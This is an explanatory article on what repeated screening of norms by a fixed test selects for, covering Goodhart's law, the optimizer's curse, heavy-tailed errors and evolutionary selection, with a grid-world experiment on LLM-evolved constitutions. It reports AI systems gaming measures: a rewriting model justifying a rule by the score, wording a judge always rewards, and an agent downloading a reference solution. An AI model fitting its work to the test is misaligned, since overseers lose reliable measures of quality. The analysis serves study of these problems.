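# Repeatedly screening norms with a fixed value test: what gets selected

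## What is a fixed value filter for norms, and what can go wrong with it?

A fixed value filter for norms is a test of value that people or programs apply to one proposed norm after another, without changing the test or the pass mark. A norm is a statement of how to act, such as "keep your promises". Philosophers have long proposed such filters for moral rules. Under the best known, Immanuel Kant's, a rule passes only if one could will that everybody act on it. With language models, a program can now write dozens of norms, score each one and keep those that score highest. The score may come from a simulated society or from agreement with recorded human choices. Whatever the test, a norm may pass it without being good.

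### An example, and some terms

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. Six AI agents, each run by a language model, live on a six-by-six grid in two teams of three. One team has to collect wood, the other stone and gems. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has delivered least, so an agent can survive by hurting a rival as well as by working. All six follow the same constitution, a ranked list of rules in plain English, and are to follow the higher-ranked rule when two apply.

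The program rates each constitution by a "Stability Score":

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is how much of the two building projects the agents complete, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C measures attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. The program simulates each constitution twice and averages the results. It then picks a constitution, usually one with a high score, and gives it to a language model with its score, asking the model to improve it. The program tests the new version in the same way. After thirty rounds, it returns the constitution with the highest score.

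| Term | Meaning | In the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A statement of how to act | "Deposit needed resources immediately" |
| Norm set, or constitution | A list of norms for use together, sometimes in order of priority | The ranked list that all six agents follow |
| Criterion | How good a norm or norm set really is | How well the agents fare as a society |
| Score | What the test actually measures | S, averaged over two runs |
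| Filter | A test together with the rule that decides who passes | S, plus the rules for choosing parents and the final winner |
| Fixed filter | A filter whose test and pass rule stay the same however many candidates it has judged | The same formula in round 1 and round 30 |
| False pass | A norm or norm set that passes but is bad by the criterion | A high-scoring constitution under which the agents fare badly |
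| Selection strength | How small a share of the candidates survives, or how strongly the score decides who is copied | One winner from about 90 constitutions |
| Generation | One round of copying, varying and rescreening the survivors | One of the thirty rounds |

Kumar and colleagues chose the terms of the formula with welfare in mind, citing utilitarian concern for total output and John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But the program only compares values of S and does not include the criterion, so its records do not distinguish a false pass from a success. Finding a false pass requires examining the constitution by other means.

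### Sampling error and validity error

A score can differ from the criterion because of sampling error or validity error. Sampling error occurs when the test has too few cases or its runs are noisy, and more cases or runs reduce it. Validity error occurs when the test measures the wrong thing, and more cases of the same kind do not reduce it. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, describes both problems without using these names. An exam can include only a limited number of questions, which is a limit of sampling. A journal cannot know when it accepts a study whether the study will replicate, and asking more reviewers would not supply that information.

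In the grid world, each constitution was scored on only two runs. Scores from so few runs are noisy, so the top-scoring constitution tends to be lucky as well as good. Kumar and colleagues' best constitution scored 0.577 during the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs. Those ten include the two from the search, so the eight new runs should have averaged about 0.551. (The published figures are not fully consistent, because the range given for the ten runs, 0.550 to 0.570, cannot contain a pair averaging 0.577.) The drop is small on a scale with a maximum of 0.6, and extra runs were enough to reveal it.

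The formula has gaps that extra runs would not reveal. The program's code stops counting aggression at ten acts per run, so an eleventh attack does not lower the score. If survival stays the same, a rise of 40 percentage points in productivity offsets the maximum penalty for conflict. The formula also has no term for how the agents divide the work. Kumar and colleagues reject a simpler measure, total resources deposited, partly because it would not detect when one agent works and the others free-ride. Their own productivity term counts completed projects and would not detect this either.

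A test can also measure the right quantity in too narrow a setting. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used the same search to find rules for a game in which players pay tokens into a shared pool. The rules went from best to worst of three methods when the experimenters changed the payoffs so that players lost by paying in. Runs drawn from many different payoffs might have revealed this weakness, but more runs under the original payoffs could not have. A missing kind of case is therefore a validity error if the set of cases the tester draws from excludes it, and at worst a sampling error if the set includes it.

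In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines what happens when a measure counts some good features of the world and leaves out others. In his simplest example there are two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither good can fall below zero. The best feasible point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the measure counts only x, pushing x as high as possible brings y down to zero and x to about 4.25, so the total is also 4.25. That is a heavy loss for a society that began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

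The example illustrates a theorem from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth restates. When all features compete for the same limited resources, maximising the measured ones drives every unmeasured one to its lowest possible level. Total value need not fall, because that lowest level may still be high or the starting point may have been poor. The theorem also covers only the end state, where the measure is at its maximum, and not how quickly the process gets there, so a filter that picks the best of twenty drafts may stop far short of that maximum.

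### Three meanings of "repeated screening"

People use the phrase for three procedures, and the share of good norms among the survivors differs between them.

A drafter may test many candidate norms once each, discard those that fail and leave the rest unchanged. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, gives an example of this procedure using AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to norms. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 norms, 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones pass, so half the survivors are good. Screening a million norms yields more survivors, but still only half of them are good.

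A drafter may instead test the same candidates again. Whether this helps depends on the source of the test's mistakes. If they come from independent noise in each run, a second round with the same pass rates leaves 81 good norms and 9 bad ones, so 90% of the survivors are good. If they come from what the test measures, the same 90 bad norms pass every time, and the share of good norms stays at 50%.

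A drafter may also revise the candidates in light of the test and screen them again, over many generations. The post considers an extreme case where every bad candidate that fails is very similar to a bad candidate that passes. Adjusting failures until they pass then turns detectable faults into undetectable ones, and the share of good candidates probably stays at the original 10%. That figure is the author's intuition, while the 50% follows from the set-up. The post illustrates the contrast with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it does speak French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster along with the offer, and the first person to walk past can look up the translation without speaking French.

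An evolutionary search over norms falls somewhere between Alice and Bob. According to the post, a search that uses earlier scores to choose the next attempts is plausibly much nearer to Alice. But that depends on what the writer of the next attempt sees. In the grid world, the rewriting model received the score, productivity figure and conflict rate of the constitution it was rewriting, which is closer to reading the poster. One reader of the post objected that the contrast is too sharp, because both procedures change the mix of candidates and what matters is how the change relates to the test.

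### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the general name for what happens when a score stops tracking its criterion once it is put to use. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that the more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Strathern.

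Several different things can cause the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a regulator who cannot observe the true goal G and so permits only those states of the world whose measured value M reaches a threshold c. This is a fixed filter, with G as the criterion and M as the score. They distinguish four ways in which M and G come apart:

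- Regressional. The score is the criterion plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Of several hundred proposed rules for dividing chores, the top scorer is probably a decent rule that also had a lucky test.
- Extremal. Strong selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and criterion no longer holds. Norms that raise punctuality may improve a workplace over the range anyone has tried, yet the norm that scores highest of all on punctuality may sack people for a single late minute.
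- Causal. Somebody acts on the score, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the criterion. A drafter who notices that well-run towns receive few complaints adds a norm against complaining, which lowers the count and improves nothing.
- Adversarial. Another party with goals of its own exploits the test. A landlord who knows the six sample disputes on which a committee tests tenancy rules writes a rule that is fair in those six and favours landlords everywhere else.

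The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, so they can arise even when a drafter picks from a finished pile of norms. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild in their simple model, where the noise is normally distributed. Candidates above the threshold are still better on average than candidates in general, but not as good as their scores suggest. The noise may be sampling error, which changes from run to run, or validity error, which is a fixed misjudgement of each norm. The formula is the same for both, but retesting helps only with sampling error.

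*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that a filter must do harm, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more exact condition, based on the tails of the gap between score and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. As those tails grow heavier relative to the goal's own distribution, stronger selection first stops helping and then makes the expected result worse.

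### Who fits the norm to the test?

A norm is a string of words with no intentions, so it cannot recognise a test and behave well only while being tested, as a person might. When a norm fits the test better than it fits the criterion, the cause is something other than an attempt by the norm to pass.

It may come from the author. The landlord in the example above writes his rule to pass the test, and a language model that receives the score along with the draft may do something similar without any private aim. The seventh rule of Kumar and colleagues' winning constitution is that agents should not attack or steal unless attacked, because avoiding conflict "protects score". The rule may well be a good one, but the stated reason refers to the test, and its wording probably came from the performance figures in the rewriting prompt.

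The fit may also come from selection alone. Braganza treats norms and moral valuations as cultural practices that people pass on by teaching and imitation. He argues that in a competitive system, practices that score well on the system's measure spread, whatever the system's purpose. His main precedent is Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 simulation of research laboratories, *The natural selection of bad science*, in which rigour declines because laboratories with higher output pass on their methods more often. No researcher in the model changes methods in response to incentives. A later paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, says that the process requires bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and that success at those bottlenecks must correlate with measures people can exploit. Villages that copy the bylaws of whichever neighbour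 gets the best inspection grade would meet the same conditions, even if every villager were sincere.

Sincerity can still limit the drift towards practices that serve only the measure, as it does in Braganza's simulation, where the agents care to some degree about the shared goal. The copying villages would need a similar concern, or a better inspection, to limit that drift. Keeping the inspector's checklist secret would hinder an author who writes to pass, but it would not stop the villages from copying whatever had happened to score well.

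## Does a single screening select for the test or for what it was meant to track?

Any screening selects for high scores. It also selects for good norms, but only to the extent that they score higher than bad ones. This extent depends on the initial mix of candidates and the kind of mistake the test makes.

### Counting passes and failures

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 candidates were good, and a test that passed 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones left 90 of each. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

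odds of good among survivors = odds of good at the start × (pass rate of good ÷ pass rate of bad)

The odds that a survivor is good are 100/900 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or one good norm set for every bad one. Screening has raised the share of good norm sets from 10% to 50%, so it does select for the criterion. Half the survivors are still false passes, because bad candidates outnumbered good ones nine to one at the start. Screening does little when good candidates are rarer and the test is weaker. If 1% of candidates are good and a good one is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, about 2% of the survivors are good.

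For repeat runs of the test, the table adds a mixed case to the two extremes already described, in which errors either never change or are fresh each time. In the mixed case, 45 of the bad norm sets have a fault the test never detects, and each of the other 855 has about a 5% chance of passing by luck on any run.

| Errors of the test | After one run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
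| Same verdict every time | 90 good, 90 bad (50% good) | 90 good, 90 bad (50%) | 90 good, 90 bad (50%) |
| Fresh errors on each run | 90 good, 90 bad (50%) | 81 good, 9 bad (90%) | 73 good, 1 bad (99%) |
| Half the false passes permanent | 90 good, 90 bad (50%) | 81 good, 47 bad (63%) | 73 good, 45 bad (62%) |

In the mixed case, a third run slightly lowers the share of good norm sets among the survivors. By then, almost all the remaining bad sets are ones that always pass the test, while each run still rejects a tenth of the good ones by accident.

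### Fresh drafts and revised drafts

A drafter who needs only one norm set can follow Alice's method from the Alignment Forum post, writing and testing independent drafts until one passes. The draft that passes has a 50% chance of being good no matter how many failed before it, so retrying does not by itself game the test.

If the drafter instead edits each failure until it passes, as in Bob's case, all 1,000 norm sets survive. The share of good ones stays at 10% if the edits only hide faults, but edits may also repair them. If editing makes 400 of the 810 bad norm sets that fail at first good, half of the final 1,000 are good, and editing does as well as discarding.

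A reply on the same forum generalizes this point. Working towards the test changes both the share of good candidates at the start and the ratio of the pass rates, which are the two quantities on the right-hand side of Bayes' rule. Editing usually weakens the test, but it can still give better survivors than discarding if it improves the candidates enough to outweigh that.

The argument for discarding also assumes that the drafts are independent and come from a source whose quality is known. A commenter on the original post doubted this, since ideas from the same field tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the drafter is equally likely to be skilled, producing good norm sets 19% of the time, or poor, producing them 1% of the time. The average is still 10%. If the first draft passes, it has a 50% chance of being good, as before. If nine drafts fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only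 about 28%, because nine failures make it more likely that the drafter is poor.

The reply also raises cost as an objection. At these pass rates, 18% of drafts pass, so a drafter who can afford only three has a 45% chance of getting at least one pass. If none passes, the drafter must either go without a norm set or use a failed one, which has about a 1% chance of being good. On such a small budget, improving the first draft can matter more than keeping the test reliable. The reply is about AI training runs that cost billions of dollars. A language model can draft norms cheaply, so the objection is weaker for norms, unless testing each one is expensive.

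### Graded scores and regression to the mean

Many tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the filter keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose the score and the criterion are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and their relationship is a straight line with scatter around it. Let ρ be the correlation between them, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Keeping the top 10% then raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations and the average criterion value by ρ times 1.755 of its own standard deviations.

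| Share kept | Gain in score | Gain in criterion, ρ = 0.9 | Gain in criterion, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 1.33 |

Measured in standard deviations, the criterion always gains less than the score. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which statisticians call regression to the mean. When the score and the criterion correlate at ρ = 0.5, about 16% of the norms in the top tenth by score are below average by the criterion.

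But in every column the gain increases as the filter gets stricter. When score and criterion are jointly normal and positively correlated, stricter screening always gives better survivors on average. Their scores overstate how good they are, but the score is still the best available guide to which ones to keep.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this exaggeration the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased (right on average). This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

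Their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

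The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced figures from their original paper that were too low because of a simulation error. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

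So the curse need not lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the error is in the forecast. A town that adopts the highest-scoring of thirty parking rules may well have picked the best one, but the rule will still work less well than the trial suggested.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect on texts somewhat like norms. They had language models rewrite the short instructions they followed in tasks such as classifying questions. The program scored four rewrites on a small set of test items and kept the best if it beat the existing instruction. Hu and Tang then checked the winners on 600 other items. The original scores of first-round winners had overstated the improvement by 9.1 percentage points with 16 test items, by 3.2 with 64 and by only 0.1 with 256.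 The overstatement was sampling error, which more items of the same kind nearly removed.

Hu and Tang's model describes both regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse with one formula. Let h² be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is h² times its measured lead. The remaining (1 − h²) of the measured lead is the optimizer's curse. If the score is the criterion plus independent error, h² equals ρ², the squared correlation between score and criterion. At ρ = 0.9, a winning norm with a measured lead of 10 points is therefore expected to be 8.1 points better than average.

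Accepting a new norm only when it outscores the old one can make the exaggeration worse. Suppose a new norm is truly worse than the old one by one standard deviation of the error. It can be accepted only if error raises its score enough to hide the difference, and Hu and Tang calculate that the scores of such accepted norms overstate their worth by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before testing, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior expectation, this changes the forecast but not the ranking. If some are much noisier than others, it can also change the ranking.

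### Goodhart's curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, shows how much unequal noise can matter. In its example, five options are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest belongs to a bad option about nine times in ten, because only the bad options have errors large enough to produce a very high estimate. Exotic norms could beat familiar ones in the same way if the judges' opinions of the exotic ones varied widely.

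The entry uses "Goodhart's curse", a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Someone who selects strongly for a measure will tend to find the cases where the measure is higher than the true value. In some of these cases the measure has been estimated wrongly, which extra runs can correct. In others the error is in how the measure is defined, as with the grid world's cap on counted attacks, and extra runs can't correct it.

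Smith and Winkler's remedy has a similar limit. As Arbital points out, it assumes that the decision-maker's prior expectations and noise estimates are correct. In a large enough search, they may be wrong for the option that wins.

Arbital also says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies, but it reports Scott Garrabrant's observation that the curse does not apply in the jointly normal case. Finding out when stricter screening does harm therefore requires looking at other cases.

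### When stricter screening makes the survivors worse

One such case needs only two groups of candidates, good and bad, whose scores each follow a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case for programs that generate many answers to a problem and keep the highest-scoring one. If good answers score higher on average but the scores of bad answers vary more, mild selection favours the good answers because the averages matter most, while strong selection favours the bad ones because the spread matters most.

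The same thing happens with norms and a pass mark. Take 5,000 good norms with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 5,000 bad ones with scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5:

| Pass mark | Good norms that pass | Bad norms that pass | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,207 | 2,500 | 63% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,262 | 66% |
| 2 | 793 | 456 | 63% |
| 3 | 114 | 114 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 19 | 26% |

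At a pass mark of 3, the filter keeps about 2% of the norms, and the share of good norms among those kept is the same as before screening. At any stricter pass mark, the drafter would do better to pick norms at random.

Yano and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly exp(d²/2s²) candidates before the highest-scoring bad norm scores as high as the highest-scoring good one, where d is the gap between the two groups' average scores and s is the difference between their standard deviations. In the example, d is 1 and s is 0.5, which gives about 7 candidates. If the standard deviation of the bad norms' scores were 1.25 instead of 1.5, the figure would be about 3,000. A drafter who did not know the two standard deviations accurately could not tell whether searching through a hundred candidates was safe.

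Stricter screening can also do harm with a single group of candidates if the error has a thick tail, meaning that very large errors are not very rare. If errors are normally distributed, which gives them a thin tail, one above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. If they follow a power law, doubling an error's size divides its frequency by a fixed number, such as 16, however large the error already is. A norm with an enormous score is then more likely to have had an enormous error than to be extremely good.

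El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases in which the score is the criterion plus an independent error. With normal distributions, the correlation between score and criterion among the survivors falls towards zero as the filter gets stricter, but extremely slowly. With a criterion that lies between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, that correlation becomes negative. The survivors' average on the criterion rises at first, then falls, and in the limit returns to the average of the unscreened candidates.

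They derive a rule of thumb from this: the share of candidates kept should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). That is roughly the top 49% for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under this rule, a drafter whose test looks excellent, with ρ = 0.9, should do little more than discard the worse half of the norms.

The rule depends on strong conditions. It assumes an independent power-law error, and the proof behind it covers only the limit where the error is very small compared with the variation in the criterion. At ρ = 0.9 the error is almost half as large as that variation. The rule also leaves out constants that matter. An exact calculation with ρ = 0.9, a criterion spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an error whose density falls as the fifth power of its size gives these averages for the survivors:

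| Share kept | Average worth of survivors |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 |
| Top 13% | 0.87 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.68 |

In this model, the best cut is near the top 13%, and even the top 1% are better on average than the top 49%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are right that excessive strictness does harm here, but a 49% cut is far too cautious.

The candidates' worth can also have a thick tail. If a few norms are enormously better than the rest, and such norms are more common than errors of the same size, the highest scores mostly go to them and strict screening works very well. Even when the error has the thicker tail, the harm may appear only when screening is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations with a power-law criterion, the harm appeared only when the filter kept about one candidate in four million.

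In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about keeping only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. Both assume that error and true value are independent. If the error has a thick tail and the true value has a sufficiently thinner one, the survivors' average true value returns to that of the unscreened candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, as with normal errors, and true value has no upper limit, the survivors' average true value rises without limit.

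As a reader of the original posts objected, "catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, because the screening is wasted effort but leaves survivors no worse than a random sample.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores two language-model judges gave to text. One judge's scores for 16,000 replies from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors are thin-tailed but doesn't prove it. Such judges could also score norms, though an unusual constitution might produce larger errors than an ordinary chat reply.

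### Is independent error plausible?

Independence means that the size and direction of the error are unrelated to how good the candidate is. Kwa and colleagues concede that this "seems to be violated in practice". A reviewer on the Alignment Forum objected more strongly that a measure usually works well in the ordinary cases for which people chose it and breaks down in unfamiliar ones. A panel may judge ordinary norms accurately but be badly wrong about a norm written to manipulate panels. The norm's content would cause that error, so it would not be random noise.

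Selection can work better or worse when the error is not independent of the criterion. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps the normal distributions but lets the error depend on the criterion. The survivors still get better without limit as the threshold rises if the criterion varies more than the error. A negative relation between the two helps in most cases, because a candidate must then do better on the criterion to reach the same score.

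The outcome can be much worse when the error has a thick tail and also depends on worth. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors occur mainly among candidates of low worth, and the average worth of the survivors falls to the lowest possible value as the threshold rises. In this example a somewhat thinner tail makes the fall faster, so the thickness of the tail alone does not determine the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the survivors become infinitely bad, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of worth. Only the thickness of the tail changes with worth, and it is greatest for the worst candidates.

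Even thin-tailed errors can make strict screening less useful if they are larger for some candidates than for others. In an example from the forum discussion, the true value of candidate norms follows a standard normal distribution. Norms within one standard deviation of average have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the test measures all the others perfectly. If every norm had that error, the average value of those that just reach a high threshold would be a fifth of the threshold, and would keep rising with it. When only mediocre norms have the error, the average levels off at 1, because mediocre norms with lucky scores are far more common than extraordinary norms. The contributor guessed that it would level off at 0, but the highest scores among mediocre norms tend to come from the best of them. Removing the error for the best and worst norms therefore makes the test more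 accurate overall but makes strict screening less useful.

### A few candidates with the right wording

Errors that depend on the candidate can be analyzed without special mathematics. Suppose 10 of 10,000 norm sets contain wording that earns the top score regardless of the norm set's worth, such as a phrase that a language-model judge always rewards. For simplicity, assume that the test measures the other 9,990 perfectly and that the 10 are of average worth.

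| Share kept | Norm sets with the special wording | Average worth of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1% | 1.74 |
| Top 100 | 10% | 2.43 |
| Top 20 | 50% | 1.68 |
| Top 10 | 100% | 0 |

Worth is measured in standard deviations above the average of all 10,000, on a normal distribution. A drafter who tightened the filter from 1,000 survivors to 100 would see a real improvement and might reasonably tighten it further, but at 10 survivors the screening would have achieved nothing.

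The usual checks would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If norm sets with the special wording scored 4.5 standard deviations above average, the correlation between score and worth across all 10,000 norm sets would still be about 0.99. A random spot check of 100 norm sets would miss all ten winners about 90% of the time. Running the test again would give the same scores. The drafter could discover the problem quickly by reading the ten winners, but would have to judge them on something other than the score.

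*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that something similar can happen with statistical models that recommend treatments. In its example, the model is accurate and calibrated overall, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst uses separate data to choose the treatment and to evaluate it. The recommended treatment still achieves nothing, because the model is wrong in the sparsely sampled region where its prediction is highest.

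*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that introduced the same fault deliberately. The experimenters altered the scores of the highest-rated computer-written summaries so that, among those, better summaries scored lower. All the other scores stayed accurate. Picking the top-scoring summary became more likely to go wrong as the number of candidates grew.

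Both of these cases are constructed, so they show what can happen but not how often. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate a frequency in small simulated worlds. They had a learning program pursue a measure more and more strongly, and they varied how much the measure differed from the true goal. In 19.3% of 30,400 trials, performance on the true goal rose and then fell. The figure depends on how they generated the worlds and the measures, and their program learned a course of action rather than choosing from a finished list.

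*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found less cause for concern in a practical setting, where a language model repeatedly chose the most promising of several next steps for an AI agent working on computer tasks. Cheating was rare in the 2,300 successful attempts checked, and it was not significantly more common with this kind of selection. In one task, however, the selecting model chose the steps that led the agent to download and read the reference solution.

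A drafter who suspects a problem at the top of the ranking can choose at random from the top 100 instead of taking the winner. In the example with the special wording, that reduces the chance of adopting a specially worded norm set from 100% to 10%, but it sometimes passes over the best candidate when the scores are sound. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar policy on robot-control models, drawing at random with better odds for higher scores. This policy brought only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

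## What changes when the survivors are varied and screened again?

A drafter who screens a fixed collection of norm sets can't get anything better than the best one in it. Copying the survivors, changing the copies slightly and screening again removes that limit, because each generation starts from the winners of the last. But a norm set that passes by mistake can then be copied into later generations, whereas in a single screening it remains one candidate among many.

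### Copying without any changes

Copying alone makes a difference. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 norm sets contain wording that always earns the top score. The drafter keeps the top 1,000, makes ten copies of each to get back to 10,000, and applies the same filter again.

| Screening | Survivors with the special wording | Average worth of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1.74 |
| Second | 10% | 2.43 |
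| Third | 100% | 0 |

These are the figures for keeping the top 1,000, the top 100 and the top 10 in a single screening. Three rounds of a mild filter amount to one round of a very strict one, even though the drafter kept the top tenth each time.

By the third round, all 1,000 survivors are copies of ten originals, so they are no longer independent draws. If one has a hidden fault, its relatives have it too, so a spot check of 100 survivors gives no more information than a check of the ten originals. The rule that half of passing drafts are good held for Alice's independent drafts but fails here. If every draft in a later generation descends from one bad norm set whose fault the test never detects, the whole generation can pass despite being bad.

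Luck is different, because a copy has to take the test again and is no more likely to be lucky than any other candidate. It therefore helps to split a score into three parts:

score = worth + test-fitting + luck

Worth is the norm set's value by the criterion. Test-fitting is the validity error, which copies inherit along with the text, and luck is the sampling error. (A program that stores a norm set's first score and never retests it makes the luck permanent for that norm set, though not for its rewritten copies.)

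### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

Population geneticists have a general formula for such loops, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. In words, the average of a feature changes for two reasons: candidates with more of the feature leave more or fewer copies, and the copies differ from their originals. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the feature in a candidate, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the average change from the candidate to its copies. A bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance, and E is the average over all candidates.

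Suppose four norm sets are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively. The copies are worth 4, 6, 8 and 8, an average of 6.5, so the first term is 1.5. If a careless rewrite then lowers the copies' value by 0.5 on average, the second term is −0.5 and the next generation averages 6.

The second term matters when the rewriter has access to the scores. Random changes may leave average test-fitting unchanged. A language model that receives the scores and rewrites norms to raise them may add test-fitting to every copy, which raises the average even if the filter then keeps every copy.

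Plant and animal breeders use a simpler formula for cases where the copies differ from their parents only at random:

R = h²S

S is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average of all candidates, and R is the average score of their offspring minus that same average. The factor h² is the share of the variation in scores that offspring inherit. Hu and Tang's formula for the true lead of a winning instruction has the same form. But offspring inherit test-fitting as well as worth. Suppose worth has a variance of 1, test-fitting 1 and luck 2, all independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2, and the top 10% average 3.51 points above the mean of all candidates. Half of the variation is heritable, so their offspring lead by 1.755 points. Only half of that lead, 0.88 points, comes from worth. A high h² shows that the scores will hold up on a retest, but it doesn't show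 that the norms are good.

### When worth and test-fitting both raise the score

With luck left out, the score is worth plus test-fitting. If the two are uncorrelated, each feature's covariance with the score is simply its own variance. The gain per generation is then

gain in a feature = i × (variance of the feature) ÷ (standard deviation of the score)

where i is the parents' lead in standard deviations of the score, 1.755 for the top 10%.

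| Variance of worth | Variance of test-fitting | Gain in worth | Gain in test-fitting | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.84 |

Once worth has a tenth of the variance of test-fitting, it gains a tenth as much per generation as test-fitting does. The score still rises at about three quarters of its original pace. It would rise just as fast if the variances were swapped, so a drafter who watches only the score cannot tell which feature has lost most of its variance.

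Screening removes variation and rewriting adds more, so over many generations the added variation determines the outcome. If the distributions stay roughly normal, each screening removes the same fraction k of every feature's covariance with the score, and each rewrite adds new variance m. The covariance settles at m/k, where the amount removed equals the amount added. Each feature's share of the rise in score therefore equals its share of the new variation. If the top 10% survive each screening, k is about 0.83. If rewriting adds a variance of 0.1 to worth and 1 to test-fitting in each generation, worth eventually gains 0.18 per generation and test-fitting gains 1.84.

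This result holds even when the two features become correlated. Screening makes their correlation negative, because a norm set that passes with little worth must have a lot of test-fitting. When the two features start with equal variances, their correlation among the top 10% is about −0.7 after one screening.

Whether worth or test-fitting runs out of room to improve first depends on the subject and on the rewriter. A rule for sharing chores can only be so fair, but a language model may keep finding new phrases that raise a judge's score, in which case worth stops improving first. If the test has just one gap, such as the grid world's failure to count attacks after the tenth, test-fitting may run out first. Once every survivor exploits the gap, selection goes back to favouring worth, although the survivors still exploit the gap.

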